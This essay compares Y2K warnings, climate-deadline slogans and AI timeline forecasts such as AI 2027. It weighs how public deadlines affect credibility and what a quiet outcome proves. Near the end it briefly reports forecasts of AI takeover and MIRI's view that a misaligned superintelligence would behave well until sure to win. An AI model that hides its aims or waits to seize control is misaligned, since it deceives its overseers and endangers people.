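Liability comes closest to putting AI developers in the position of a company with a Y2K fault, because it would make them pay for harm that now falls on others. The 1999 act did the reverse, limiting lawsuits when suppliers already knew what to repair and needed time to do it. AI developers don't yet know how to repair the fault that matters most, so the threat of lawsuits would have to make them search for a solution or hold back until they have one.

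It could do this for harms like the break-ins of 2026, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It can't do much about a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China, although the United States could offer to enforce its own limits in return for Chinese ones. By the MIRI team's estimate, restrictions by the United States alone would delay the most dangerous systems by about six months, which is less time than the SAFE AI Act would need to take effect.

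## Telling the public how long is left

Restrictions like these need public support, and people seeking it often announce how little time is left. Climate campaigners have given such deadlines since 2018, when "we have 12 years" became a slogan. A lead author of the report behind the slogan later asked protesters to be wary of it. Anyone who names a year for dangerous AI can expect many of the same objections.

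### How a range of dates became "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two of its findings mentioned 2030:

- If warming continued at its current rate, the world would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away.
- To limit warming to 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut CO2 emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

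The first is a forecast that assumes nothing changes, and the second is a milestone on the way to net zero. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Asayama and colleagues trace the 12 years to the early end of the range. The headline omitted that the range ran for another 22 years, that it assumed a constant rate of warming, and that the IPCC had not equated 1.5 °C with catastrophe.

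The message became cruder as it spread. Within a week, Axios' *How the climate debate changed this week* (2018) said that some stories amounted to an inaccurate and "utterly immobilizing" message of "act now or we all die". In January 2019 The Hill quoted congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as saying the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, cites this statement and one from February 2021, when former secretary of state John Kerry said nine years were left to avert the worst consequences.

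Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, explained the 12-year figure in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He put warming at just over 1 °C, rising by a little more than 0.2 °C per decade, so the world would reach 1.5 °C around 2040. But warming could already have been 1.2 °C and rising by 0.25 °C per decade, in which case the remaining 0.3 °C would take 12 years. The slogan therefore presented a plausible early date as the expected one.

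By 2026 scientists expected human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, a decade sooner than Allen's best estimate. The slogan's early date now looks about right, which is better than its critics might have expected, though its suggestion that sudden catastrophe would follow has not held up.

Countdown clocks made the date even more exact. Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany put clocks on their websites showing how long remained until the carbon budgets for 1.5 °C and 2 °C ran out. Asayama compares the German clock with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947 to warn of nuclear war. Experts choose the Doomsday Clock's minutes to midnight as a metaphor, whereas a carbon clock counts down real seconds to a calculated date.

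Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, quotes a countdown of 6 years, 333 days, 18 hours, 52 minutes and 25 seconds. Small revisions to the estimate of past warming can move such a deadline by a year, so the days, hours, minutes and seconds are false precision. The countdown also omits the chosen probability of staying below the warming limit, and changing that probability can move the deadline by a decade.

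Hayes also quotes a headline in which the time left dropped from 12 years to 18 months. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, collected coverage of the IPCC's 2023 report, including a Guardian headline describing it as a "final warning" to act now "or it's too late". Someone who had followed the news since 2018 might reasonably have wondered whether this warning really was the final one.

### What critics say a deadline does

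Asayama and colleagues call this way of talking "deadline-ism", because it presents climate change as having a fixed date after which action is too late. They worry that governments facing a tight deadline will be tempted to extend it through overshoot or solar geoengineering. Governments have since accepted overshoot, but this is weak evidence against deadlines, because the world kept emitting about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and would have passed 1.5 °C with or without a countdown clock.

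A deadline can also narrow what people think about. Asayama draws on Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that a shortage of money or time helps people concentrate on the most pressing matter, an advantage they call the "focus dividend". The drawback is "tunnelling", in which people neglect everything that seems less urgent.

In climate policy, people may then judge a measure only by whether it meets the numerical target. For example, a campaigner might want to leave the least efficient fossil fuel reserves in the ground to stay within a carbon budget. Some of the poorest countries might want to extract those same reserves to meet basic needs, and the size of the budget doesn't show whether stopping them would be fair. Asayama fears that experts would end up managing the climate while voters merely followed the science.

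Asayama's own article contains a good counterexample, a case where a deadline led people to widen the debate. The Green New Deal, which Ocasio-Cortez sponsored, grew partly out of the urgency of the 12-year message. It covered health care, housing and jobs as well as emissions, and Asayama praises it for bringing justice into climate policy.

Asayama and colleagues also worry about emergency powers. Parliaments, cities and universities declared climate emergencies in the months after the IPCC report. These declarations don't specify any action, so someone else could use them to justify solar geoengineering or more authoritarian government. Asayama and colleagues don't name a government that has done this, so their point is a warning about what might happen. Asayama later pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Western governments treated policy largely as a technical matter. That makes the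 worry more credible, but those governments were reacting to a disease that was already killing people, not to a countdown.

The most important objection for AI is that announcing a deadline can damage scientists' credibility. Asayama and colleagues warn that, because climate change is mostly gradual, people who expect a sudden catastrophe may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. Allen makes the same point about the teenagers who were on strike in 2019. By 2030, he wrote, they would probably see about another quarter of a degree of warming, roughly as much as since the 1990s. He asked what they would think when it did not feel like Armageddon to most of them.

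Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) relays a similar warning from Scientific American that climate sceptics would use the date against the science if the world got close to 2030 in reasonable shape. 2030 is still three years away, so nobody can say yet how much the slogan will reduce trust.

Allen thinks the other reading of the slogan, that people have 12 years to act, is just as misleading. In the scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, emissions fall by about half by 2030, so the cuts have to start immediately. Missing that milestone would leave more CO2 for someone to remove later, but it would not mean that the effort had failed.

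Allen would tell people the size of that bill instead. Removing CO2 from the air cost £150 to £500 a tonne in 2019, excluding storage. At £200 a tonne, each year's emissions of 40 billion tonnes add £8 trillion to what today's teenagers may have to pay. The average European emitted about seven tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so Allen suggests that children ask their parents to put about £1,400 a year into a trust fund. A growing bill sets no deadline that could pass uneventfully, and it gives people a reason to cut emissions whether they act early or late.

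### Two earlier attacks on the carbon budget

Some researchers had already criticized the carbon budget, the number on which the clocks were based. In May 2018, five months before the IPCC report, Oliver Geden and Glen Peters each published a commentary in Nature Geoscience. Scientific American's *How the “Carbon Budget” Is Causing Problems* describes what provoked them. A September 2017 paper had put the budget for 1.5 °C at about 700 billion tonnes, while some earlier studies had put it at 200 to 400 billion. At 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year, the budget would last more than 17 years instead of 5 to 10. The Daily Mail told its readers that scientists now considered the fear of global warming exaggerated.

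Peters, a research director at a climate institute in Norway, thought scientists had oversold the carbon budget as a single number, almost a property of the climate, when it depends on many assumptions. Geden, a German political scientist, worried more about politicians, because a government can find an estimate that leaves time to wait as long as estimates disagree. "It seems always to be five minutes to midnight," Geden said. Geden adds in Axios' *Rethinking the carbon budget message* that carbon budgets have influenced how people talk about climate policy but not what governments decide.

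Geden wanted scientists to stop saying that 1.5 °C was still feasible if governments took certain steps, and to say instead that it was not plausible unless governments took them. The two statements are logically almost the same, but a minister can quote the first as good news. Peters preferred a target such as net zero by 2050 to a global carbon budget, because a country can adopt the target without first negotiating its share of the budget.

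Net zero by 2050 is also a deadline, but for finishing a job, whereas "12 years" sounded like the time left until a disaster. If a government reaches net zero in 2052, it will have missed its target by two years, but nobody will conclude that the science was wrong.

### The case for naming a date

The simplest defence of a public deadline is that people understand time. Asayama and colleagues accept that temperatures and tonnes of CO2 convey little urgency to non-experts, and that a deadline makes a statistical idea familiar. They also say that the headlines of 2018 sparked calls for radical action, from school strikes to Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience. The order of events doesn't establish how much of this the headlines caused, but even the critics give them some credit.

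In another defence, Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What the tiny remaining 1.5C carbon budget means for climate policy* that the budget itself makes clear that the basic requirement of climate policy is to cut emissions to net zero. Peters, though critical, draws the same conclusion. A target such as a 40 percent cut does not make this clear, because people could meet it and keep emitting the other 60 percent for ever.

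Forster and Rosen's team defends the carbon budget, but by 2022 it considered the countdown clock "an increasingly uninformative way" of conveying urgency. The team estimated the remaining budget at 260 billion tonnes, just after the Global Carbon Project had estimated 380 billion, so the time left was either six and a half years or nine. Climate action was equally urgent under either estimate. Some people also misread "years left" as the time before they need to start, and others conclude that with so little time, trying is pointless.

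In UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, the climate scientist Daniel Swain agrees that there is no magical threshold, but still finds the 2030 target useful because it shows how much depends on the coming decade. This seems the most defensible use of a date, although it is hard to express in a slogan.

### An experiment with a deadline

These arguments depend partly on how people react to a deadline. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this with more than 1,000 members of an online survey panel. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes the results. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change. A second read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a third read nothing.

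| Compared with people who read nothing | Deadline article | Article refuting the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sense that they could do something about climate change | higher | higher |
| Support for political action | higher | no clear difference |

Readers of the deadline article also saw climate change as more severe than the control group did. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign that the deadline made people despair or lose interest, which counts against the prediction that it would paralyse them.

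The experiment can't support much more than that. The university reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so they may have been small. The control group read no article, so some of the difference may come from reading about climate change rather than from the deadline. The table also doesn't show that the deadline article worked better than the refutation, because one article can differ clearly from the control group and the other not, even when the two differ little from each other.

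More importantly, the participants read about a deadline that was still years away. An experiment like this can measure whether a date alarms or encourages people now, but not whether they will trust the next warning after the date has passed, which is Allen's main worry. There is little evidence that deadlines work and even less that they backfire.

### Doomsday and the year 2000

Nobody could dispute the date in the Y2K warnings, but people could exaggerate the damage. De Jager's "Doomsday 2000" succeeded where Bemer's more sober articles had failed. The title was probably not the only reason, since the year 2000 was much closer by then.

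The same vocabulary later made the warnings easy to mock, and sceptics about AI still mock them. It is hard to tell how much of the mockery the exaggeration caused, because people might have laughed at a careful warning too once midnight had passed and the power had stayed on.

Programmers could withstand the ridicule because most of it came after they had done the work and no longer needed anyone's attention or money. Climate scientists will still need both in 2031, because people will have to keep cutting emissions and removing CO2. If AI researchers name a year and it passes uneventfully, they will probably have to ask the same public to listen again, perhaps when the danger is closer.

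### A forecast with a year for a title

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) titled their scenario *AI 2027*. When they published it, 2027 was their mode, the single year in which they thought AI as good as the best human experts was most likely to arrive. Their median, the date by which they thought such AI had an even chance of existing, was later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50 percent only in late 2029. The forecaster could honestly call this forecast "AI 2027" while thinking there is a 70 percent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

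In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland says the name was one reason so many readers focused on the date. Some were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the median forecast. Lifland still thinks the effect was good overall, because many people learned that such AI could arrive soon.

The 12-year slogan similarly lost information by reducing a range to one of its dates. Newspapers chose that slogan, but the AI forecasters chose their own title. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note explaining the mode and the median.

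By then Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and in January 2026 newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* does mention that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess, but its headline suggests that a scheduled event had been postponed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replies that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some had also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. These corrections are fair, but the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later.

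### Which objections apply to AI dates

If passing the AI threshold is irreversible, governments can't extend the deadline by overshooting, but they can still choose a convenient estimate, as Geden described. This is easier with AI than with carbon. The carbon budgets that alarmed Geden differed by a factor of two or three, while AI researchers answering two similar questions in the 2023 survey gave median dates 69 years apart.

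The complaint about narrowing applies almost unchanged to AI. Lifland hoped others would write rival scenarios and build on the first, and was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. The AI Futures Project considers the speed of progress after AI matches human experts at least as important as when it does so, but says the speed gets far less attention. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article on a campaign site, argues that talk of extinction could also be a way to mask everyday harms such as copyright theft.

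Whether the worry about emergency powers applies depends on how dangerous AI is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use their latest dates to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Asayama and colleagues object to emergency language partly because it misdescribes a slow problem. If AI could disempower people within a year or two, "emergency" would be accurate, but others could still misuse the word. For example, a government that believed superintelligence was a year away might decide to build it first.

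Allen's objection that there is no cliff at 1.5 °C does not apply as easily to AI, because MIRI thinks AI does have a cliff. But even in *AI 2027*, people would not see it. Lifland explains that in the version that ends in disaster, the point of no return comes around the end of 2027, while life seems basically fine for many people until the AI takes over in 2030. A quiet year would therefore not prove this scenario wrong. Lifland and his coauthors would have to point to something else people could check, such as whether superintelligence existed.

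Jones objects that the warnings advertise the product, a problem with no counterpart in climate policy. An AI company might attract investors by announcing that its product was about to become dangerously powerful, while an oil company would gain little by saying the same of its fuel. Dates from people who sell AI therefore deserve closer scrutiny. The objection is weaker against Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, and it does not show that any particular date is wrong.

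### What a missed date should cost

Suppose a reader is equally confident in a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 and a sceptic who gives 5 percent. If 2027 ends without it, the sceptic gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the forecaster gave it 50 percent. The reader should then be about 66 percent confident in the sceptic (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50)). After three separate misses like this, that confidence should rise to 87 percent.

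If the forecaster had said 20 percent, as Kokotajlo did in early 2026, one miss would raise confidence in the sceptic only to 54 percent. A missed date is therefore evidence against the forecaster, but its weight depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Most people will remember the year and not the probability, so a forecaster who puts the year in a title will probably lose more credibility than the miss justifies.

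Some predictions have earned the distrust. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer.

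Borrowing a friend's comparison, Valentine (2025) suspects in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the whole discussion of AI doom works like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise continually but is really looping. Valentine proposes that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025.

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its authors' old forecasts to check this. The table shows their median dates for AI at least as good as top experts in virtually every cognitive task:

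| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Valentine's description fits Kokotajlo's record in the two years to January 2026, when his date moved more than three years later and so ended up further away than it was at the start. The description does not fit Lifland's record, because his date came 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025.

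Since January the dates have moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group noted in the subtitle that it had promised to update "in both directions". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

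The November update changed much more. METR's assessment of Anthropic had surprised Lifland and colleagues, who took it to mean that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. That put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that at some point in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to choose it over the best human researchers, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The group thus returned to its original year ten months after newspapers reported that the date had slipped.

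Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and with the computer simulations behind *The Limits to Growth*. Recht argues that charts and simulations lend such prophecies an "illusory objectivity". The failure of the August model supports this distrust of precise numbers, although its forecast was too late, whereas Ehrlich predicted disaster too soon.

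Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, experienced forecasters and AI experts had also expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Jones, by contrast, lists failed predictions about spam, the metaverse and trips to Mars as reasons to dismiss warnings about AI. These failures are good reasons to doubt technology executives in general, but they are weak evidence about the record of people who forecast AI. Jones also mocks a forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, but that forecast can't have failed yet.

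Forecasters can also protect their credibility by making claims that others can check before the main date arrives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. That estimate is more useful than "right" or "wrong", and readers did not have to wait until 2027 for it. This kind of check is also easier to apply than Valentine's test, because two people may disagree about whether 2028 feels like 2025.

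More forecasts can soon be checked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. That window closes in November 2027. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down, so a quiet 2027 would count against it only if nobody did. Someone needs to record in the meantime whether a slowdown takes place, so that the forecasters can't use the condition as an excuse if none does.

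## Judging afterwards whether the effort was needed

The Y2K warnings were also conditional, since computers were expected to fail only if nobody repaired them. Owners did repair most of the important ones, and 1 January 2000 passed without major disruption. More than 25 years later, people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. Anyone who cites Y2K to reassure people about AI, or to mock them for worrying, is taking a side in that dispute.

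### The case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin accepts that some critical systems needed repair in advance. For the rest, he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it breaks, as organisations do with most software bugs. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, and Quiggin thinks most such spending was wasted.

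The main evidence is that those who prepared little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. Nothing serious happened in any of these countries. Schools and small firms that had not prepared also had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January.

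Quiggin also thinks people could have predicted this. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that ratio none should have been expected in 2000 either. This argument is weaker than it looks, because owners had already repaired their critical systems. The good record of those systems in 1999, like their good record in 2000, could mean either that the repairs worked or that they weren't needed. The argument works better for poorly prepared organisations whose financial year 2000 began in 1999 without serious trouble.

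Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame if something broke. Recommending that everything be checked was safe either way, because a quiet January would look like proof that the checks had worked. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, particularly in the United States.

Some officials had doubts at the time. Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

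### Why unprepared countries might have escaped

The defenders include Thomas, the US Senate committee, GAO and the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Most of them had worked on the problem or overseen the work, so they were partly judging themselves. They point to the faults that tests had exposed before 2000, and they give several reasons why places that seemed unprepared came through:

- The Conversation argues that suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves.
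- The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thinks outsiders underestimated how much work took place in the last two months of 1999, and how far multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare.
- The committee adds that many organisations simply turned their clocks back, which avoided the failure for a while without repairing anything. Others had staff ready to run equipment by hand.
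- Thomas says systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, so one failure did not set off others.

The last of these partly supports the sceptics, because it means the danger was smaller than people thought, even without repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center also concedes that a "failure" in an embedded system often meant that a device gave managers wrong information while the service it controlled carried on. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that most embedded chips had turned out not to be sensitive to dates.

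Quiggin has two replies to the claim that unprepared countries benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The first is that, according to the official account, it was crucial to check vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad. This reply seems to overlook that once engineers establish that a controller model has no fault, its other owners can skip the check. The Center says late starters did benefit in this way.

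Quiggin's second reply is that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That might have been good advice for Australia, but not for every country at once.

### How little Italy actually spent

Both sides treat Italy as a country that did almost nothing, but it spent about $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. To compare countries of different sizes, the Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, since nobody had counted the computers:

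| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line |
|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 |
| United States | $195 |
| Italy | $97 |
| Venezuela | $38 |
| Bulgaria | $2 |

By this measure Italy spent half as much as the United States. It also started later, when repairs were much cheaper, so it may have done more than half as much work. Italy had few problems in January 2000, which is some evidence that half the American effort was enough, but this can't show what would have happened with no effort.

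Bulgaria came much closer to doing nothing. But it also relied less on computers, so its experience is weaker evidence of what would have happened in Sweden or the United States.

The index also fits poorly with part of Quiggin's explanation, because Sweden spent the most per line. Quiggin thinks the alarm was confined to English-speaking countries because they share news and rely heavily on lawsuits. According to the Senate committee, some analysts believe Denmark and the Netherlands spent as much per person as the United States.

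These figures are imprecise. The Commerce Department estimated total US spending at about $100 billion, while Gartner put it at $150–225 billion. Some of the money went on new computers that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway. Costs could be high even for a small institution. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean with fewer than 2,500 employees, needed $17 million, or more than $6,800 per employee.

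### What failed after midnight

The most alarming claim about the rollover is Thomas's list of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, and it is probably wrong. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) mentions no shutdowns. It describes minor faults at two of Spain's nine nuclear plants, one in a calculation and one that made it hard to enter restricted areas, and a fault in a weather-monitoring computer at Japan's Shika plant. The Center was collecting examples and may have missed some, but it is unlikely to have missed 15 reactor shutdowns.

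The United States lost satellite intelligence. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) says the fault was in a ground station and that the Pentagon met its most urgent needs with backup procedures before restoring full service on 3 January. Since a faulty repair caused the failure, it counts as harm done by the Y2K effort and doesn't show that the original bug was dangerous.

Two other failures could have been much worse. Systems that warn of sudden changes in wind near the ground stopped at eight American airports, in one case for more than two hours. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), GAO's testimony to Congress that January, notes that the systems had no backups, so the failure could have disrupted flights in severe weather. On 3 January the Center issued a worldwide alert about kidney dialysis machines whose automatic disinfection did not work properly. The fault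 could have spread infection between patients, but nobody reported an injury.

The error in Down's syndrome screening caused harm. According to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, the laboratory software, PathLAN, combined each woman's blood results with her age, weight and length of pregnancy.

The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* later reported the findings of an inquiry at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. Because PathLAN got their ages wrong, the hospital had told 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Nobody noticed for four months. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have an abortion.

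Fix on failure would not have prevented this, because the software kept running and nobody saw a failure to fix.

### What happened to systems nobody repaired

The best way to separate the two accounts is to look at systems that still had the fault on 1 January 2000. If the repairs prevented a disaster, these systems should have failed often and badly. If the danger was small, most should have kept working or failed harmlessly. Official reports describe several:

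| Unrepaired system | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Card software at over 7,000 small American merchants | Over 470,000 duplicate charges | Card companies withheld payments until merchants upgraded |
| Computers used to send American Medicare claims | At least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from providers who had not upgraded | Medicare returned the claims |
| Controls at a power station in Kazakhstan | Old computers could not run the plant | Staff operated it by hand, with 250 devices for each generating unit |
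| Temperature monitoring at a Venezuelan aluminium plant | The system failed | Staff ran the plant manually |
| Accounting software in Zambian ministries | It read the year as 1983 | Staff had not yet run the January accounts |

The merchants come closest to a proper comparison. The supplier had told them in February 1999 that they would need to upgrade, and the new version was free. Those who didn't install it charged customers more than once for the same purchase. These merchants averaged about 67 duplicate charges each. By 19 January more than 5,800 of them had repaired their systems, and a week later the card companies had corrected most of the charges.

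Each account is partly right. The fault was real and caused failures where owners did not repair it, but the harm was mostly small, and people could usually undo it or work around it.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, owners tended to leave alone the systems that mattered least to them, so the merchants' experience shows little about what would have happened if a large bank had left its main accounts unrepaired. Second, a small firm's success with fix on failure may have depended on larger organisations having already repaired their systems. If thousands of those organisations had also waited, there would not have been enough programmers for everyone in the first week of January.

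The other weakness is poor reporting. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some there. Companies had no reason to publicise a fault they had already corrected. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Sweden, which spent the most per telephone line, reported 87 failures by mid-January, and Japan reported 47. These numbers are probably high because both countries had unusually thorough reporting systems.

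The Center's examples also offer a rough test of whether suppliers' fixes protected late starters. If they did, software used by only one organisation should have failed more often, since no other customer could have made the supplier correct it. Several of the failures fit this pattern. The Zambian ministries had built their accounting package themselves, a contractor had designed the Venezuelan system for that one plant, and a custom-made system crashed at a small government department in Zimbabwe. But the Center didn't count the custom-made systems that kept working, so this evidence is only suggestive.

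### Which parts of the dispute are settled

Repairing large systems that depended on dates was probably worthwhile, and Quiggin and the defenders agree on this for the most critical ones. They disagree mainly about the rest, where the sceptics have the better case, at least for small firms and ordinary equipment. The feared collapse of power and telephone networks was unlikely by late 1999, partly because those networks were more resilient than people had thought.

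In a blog post also called *Y2K*, written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin notes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and suggests that people saw different parts of the problem. Quiggin and a reader who replied could both be right about the systems they saw. Quiggin sat on the board of an organisation that mainly published reports, where the official advice went as far as checking the microwave ovens. The reader said that programmers of laboratory software had found faults that would have affected a company providing pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland.

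The defenders also judge the work by what was known at the time. The Senate committee says the spending was justified because, on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, doing less would have been too risky. Fire insurance isn't a waste of money just because the house never burns down. But people can pay too much for insurance, and by the last months of 1999 test results suggested there were far fewer faulty chips than expected.

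Nobody can now say how much of the money spent on Year 2000 repairs was well spent, because no government seriously tried to find out. Neither the Australian nor the American official report compared the costs with the benefits. The Australian report was 17 pages long. The American one ran to about 30 pages without its appendices and mostly described what its authors had done.

### How much a quiet outcome proves

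People call this difficulty the prevention paradox, because successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. Davison, one of the Australian researchers who compared Y2K with climate change, told Slate that after a success "you then don't have the evidence that you've been successful."

Suppose someone begins 1999 unsure whether the danger is large or small, and gives each a 50 percent chance. If the danger is small, January 2000 has a 99 percent chance of being quiet. If the danger is large but programmers repair nearly everything, the chance of a quiet January is still, say, 90 percent. After a quiet January, this person should only slightly lower their estimate that the danger was large, from 50 percent to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or 48 percent.

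The result depends on how much repair work people did:

| Work done beforehand | Chance of a quiet January if the danger was large | Belief that the danger was large, after a quiet January |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything | 90% | 48% |
| About half | 30% | 23% |
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why Italy keeps coming up in the argument. A quiet January is strong evidence that the danger was small if the country was unprepared, but almost no evidence if it was well prepared.

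The Year 2000 case also suggests that explanations offered afterwards deserve less credit than predictions made beforehand. The Senate committee found the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising" and then listed reasons for it. Those reasons may all be true, but someone who expected disaster in Italy and didn't see one should still become less confident that the danger was large. The Center deserves more credit because it had publicly predicted since September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions, if any.

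### Why climate policy leaves better evidence

Scientists measure the temperature every year and estimate emissions, so people can see a failure to act on climate change long before the worst damage, without having to wait for a single night as they did with the Year 2000 repairs. UNEP could tell from these figures in 2026 that governments were falling short.

Successful emissions cuts would also leave evidence. If the world emits 100 billion tonnes less CO2 than it otherwise would have, the TCRE implies about 0.05 °C less warming. People can argue about how much the world would have emitted without the policy, but they have a tested way to convert the difference into warming. Nobody had a similar way to convert repaired lines of code into disasters avoided.

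Some people have used Y2K to argue against climate science. Quiggin (2009) noted in *An echo of Y2K* that global warming sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort before 1 January 2000. After the date passed quietly, Y2K became one of their standard examples of a false alarm. The IPA, an Australian think tank, began making this argument on 15 January 2000.

Quiggin publicly doubted the Y2K warnings in 1999, but he rejects using them as a reason to dismiss warnings about climate change. Decades of published research support the climate warnings, whereas almost no peer-reviewed research had assessed how serious Y2K was or whether cheaper responses would have worked. When the evidence for two dangers differs this much, a false alarm about one is weak evidence about the other. Warnings about AI likewise need to be judged on the evidence about AI.

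### What a quiet decade would show about AI

Suppose it is 2036 and AI has caused no catastrophe. There would be at least four possible explanations:

- The danger was large, but alignment worked.
- The danger was always small.
- Nobody built a system past the capability threshold, perhaps because governments had agreed to slow down.
- Somebody built a misaligned system that has not acted yet, or has done harm that nobody has noticed.

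The third did not apply to Y2K, because the year 2000 arrived whatever people did. The fourth did apply, as the Sheffield case showed, but PathLAN's mistake was not deliberately hidden. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to behave well until it is sure to win. If so, the last year before it acted would look much like the earlier quiet ones.

Even ignoring that possibility, a quiet decade might prove little. Suppose someone now thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence would be very dangerous unless developers align it, a 50 percent chance that someone will build it by 2036, and a 60 percent chance that alignment will work if it is needed. If unaligned superintelligence would be very dangerous, the decade has an 80 percent chance of being quiet (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). If not, the decade will certainly be quiet. After a quiet decade, their belief in the danger should therefore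 fall only from 50 to 44 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

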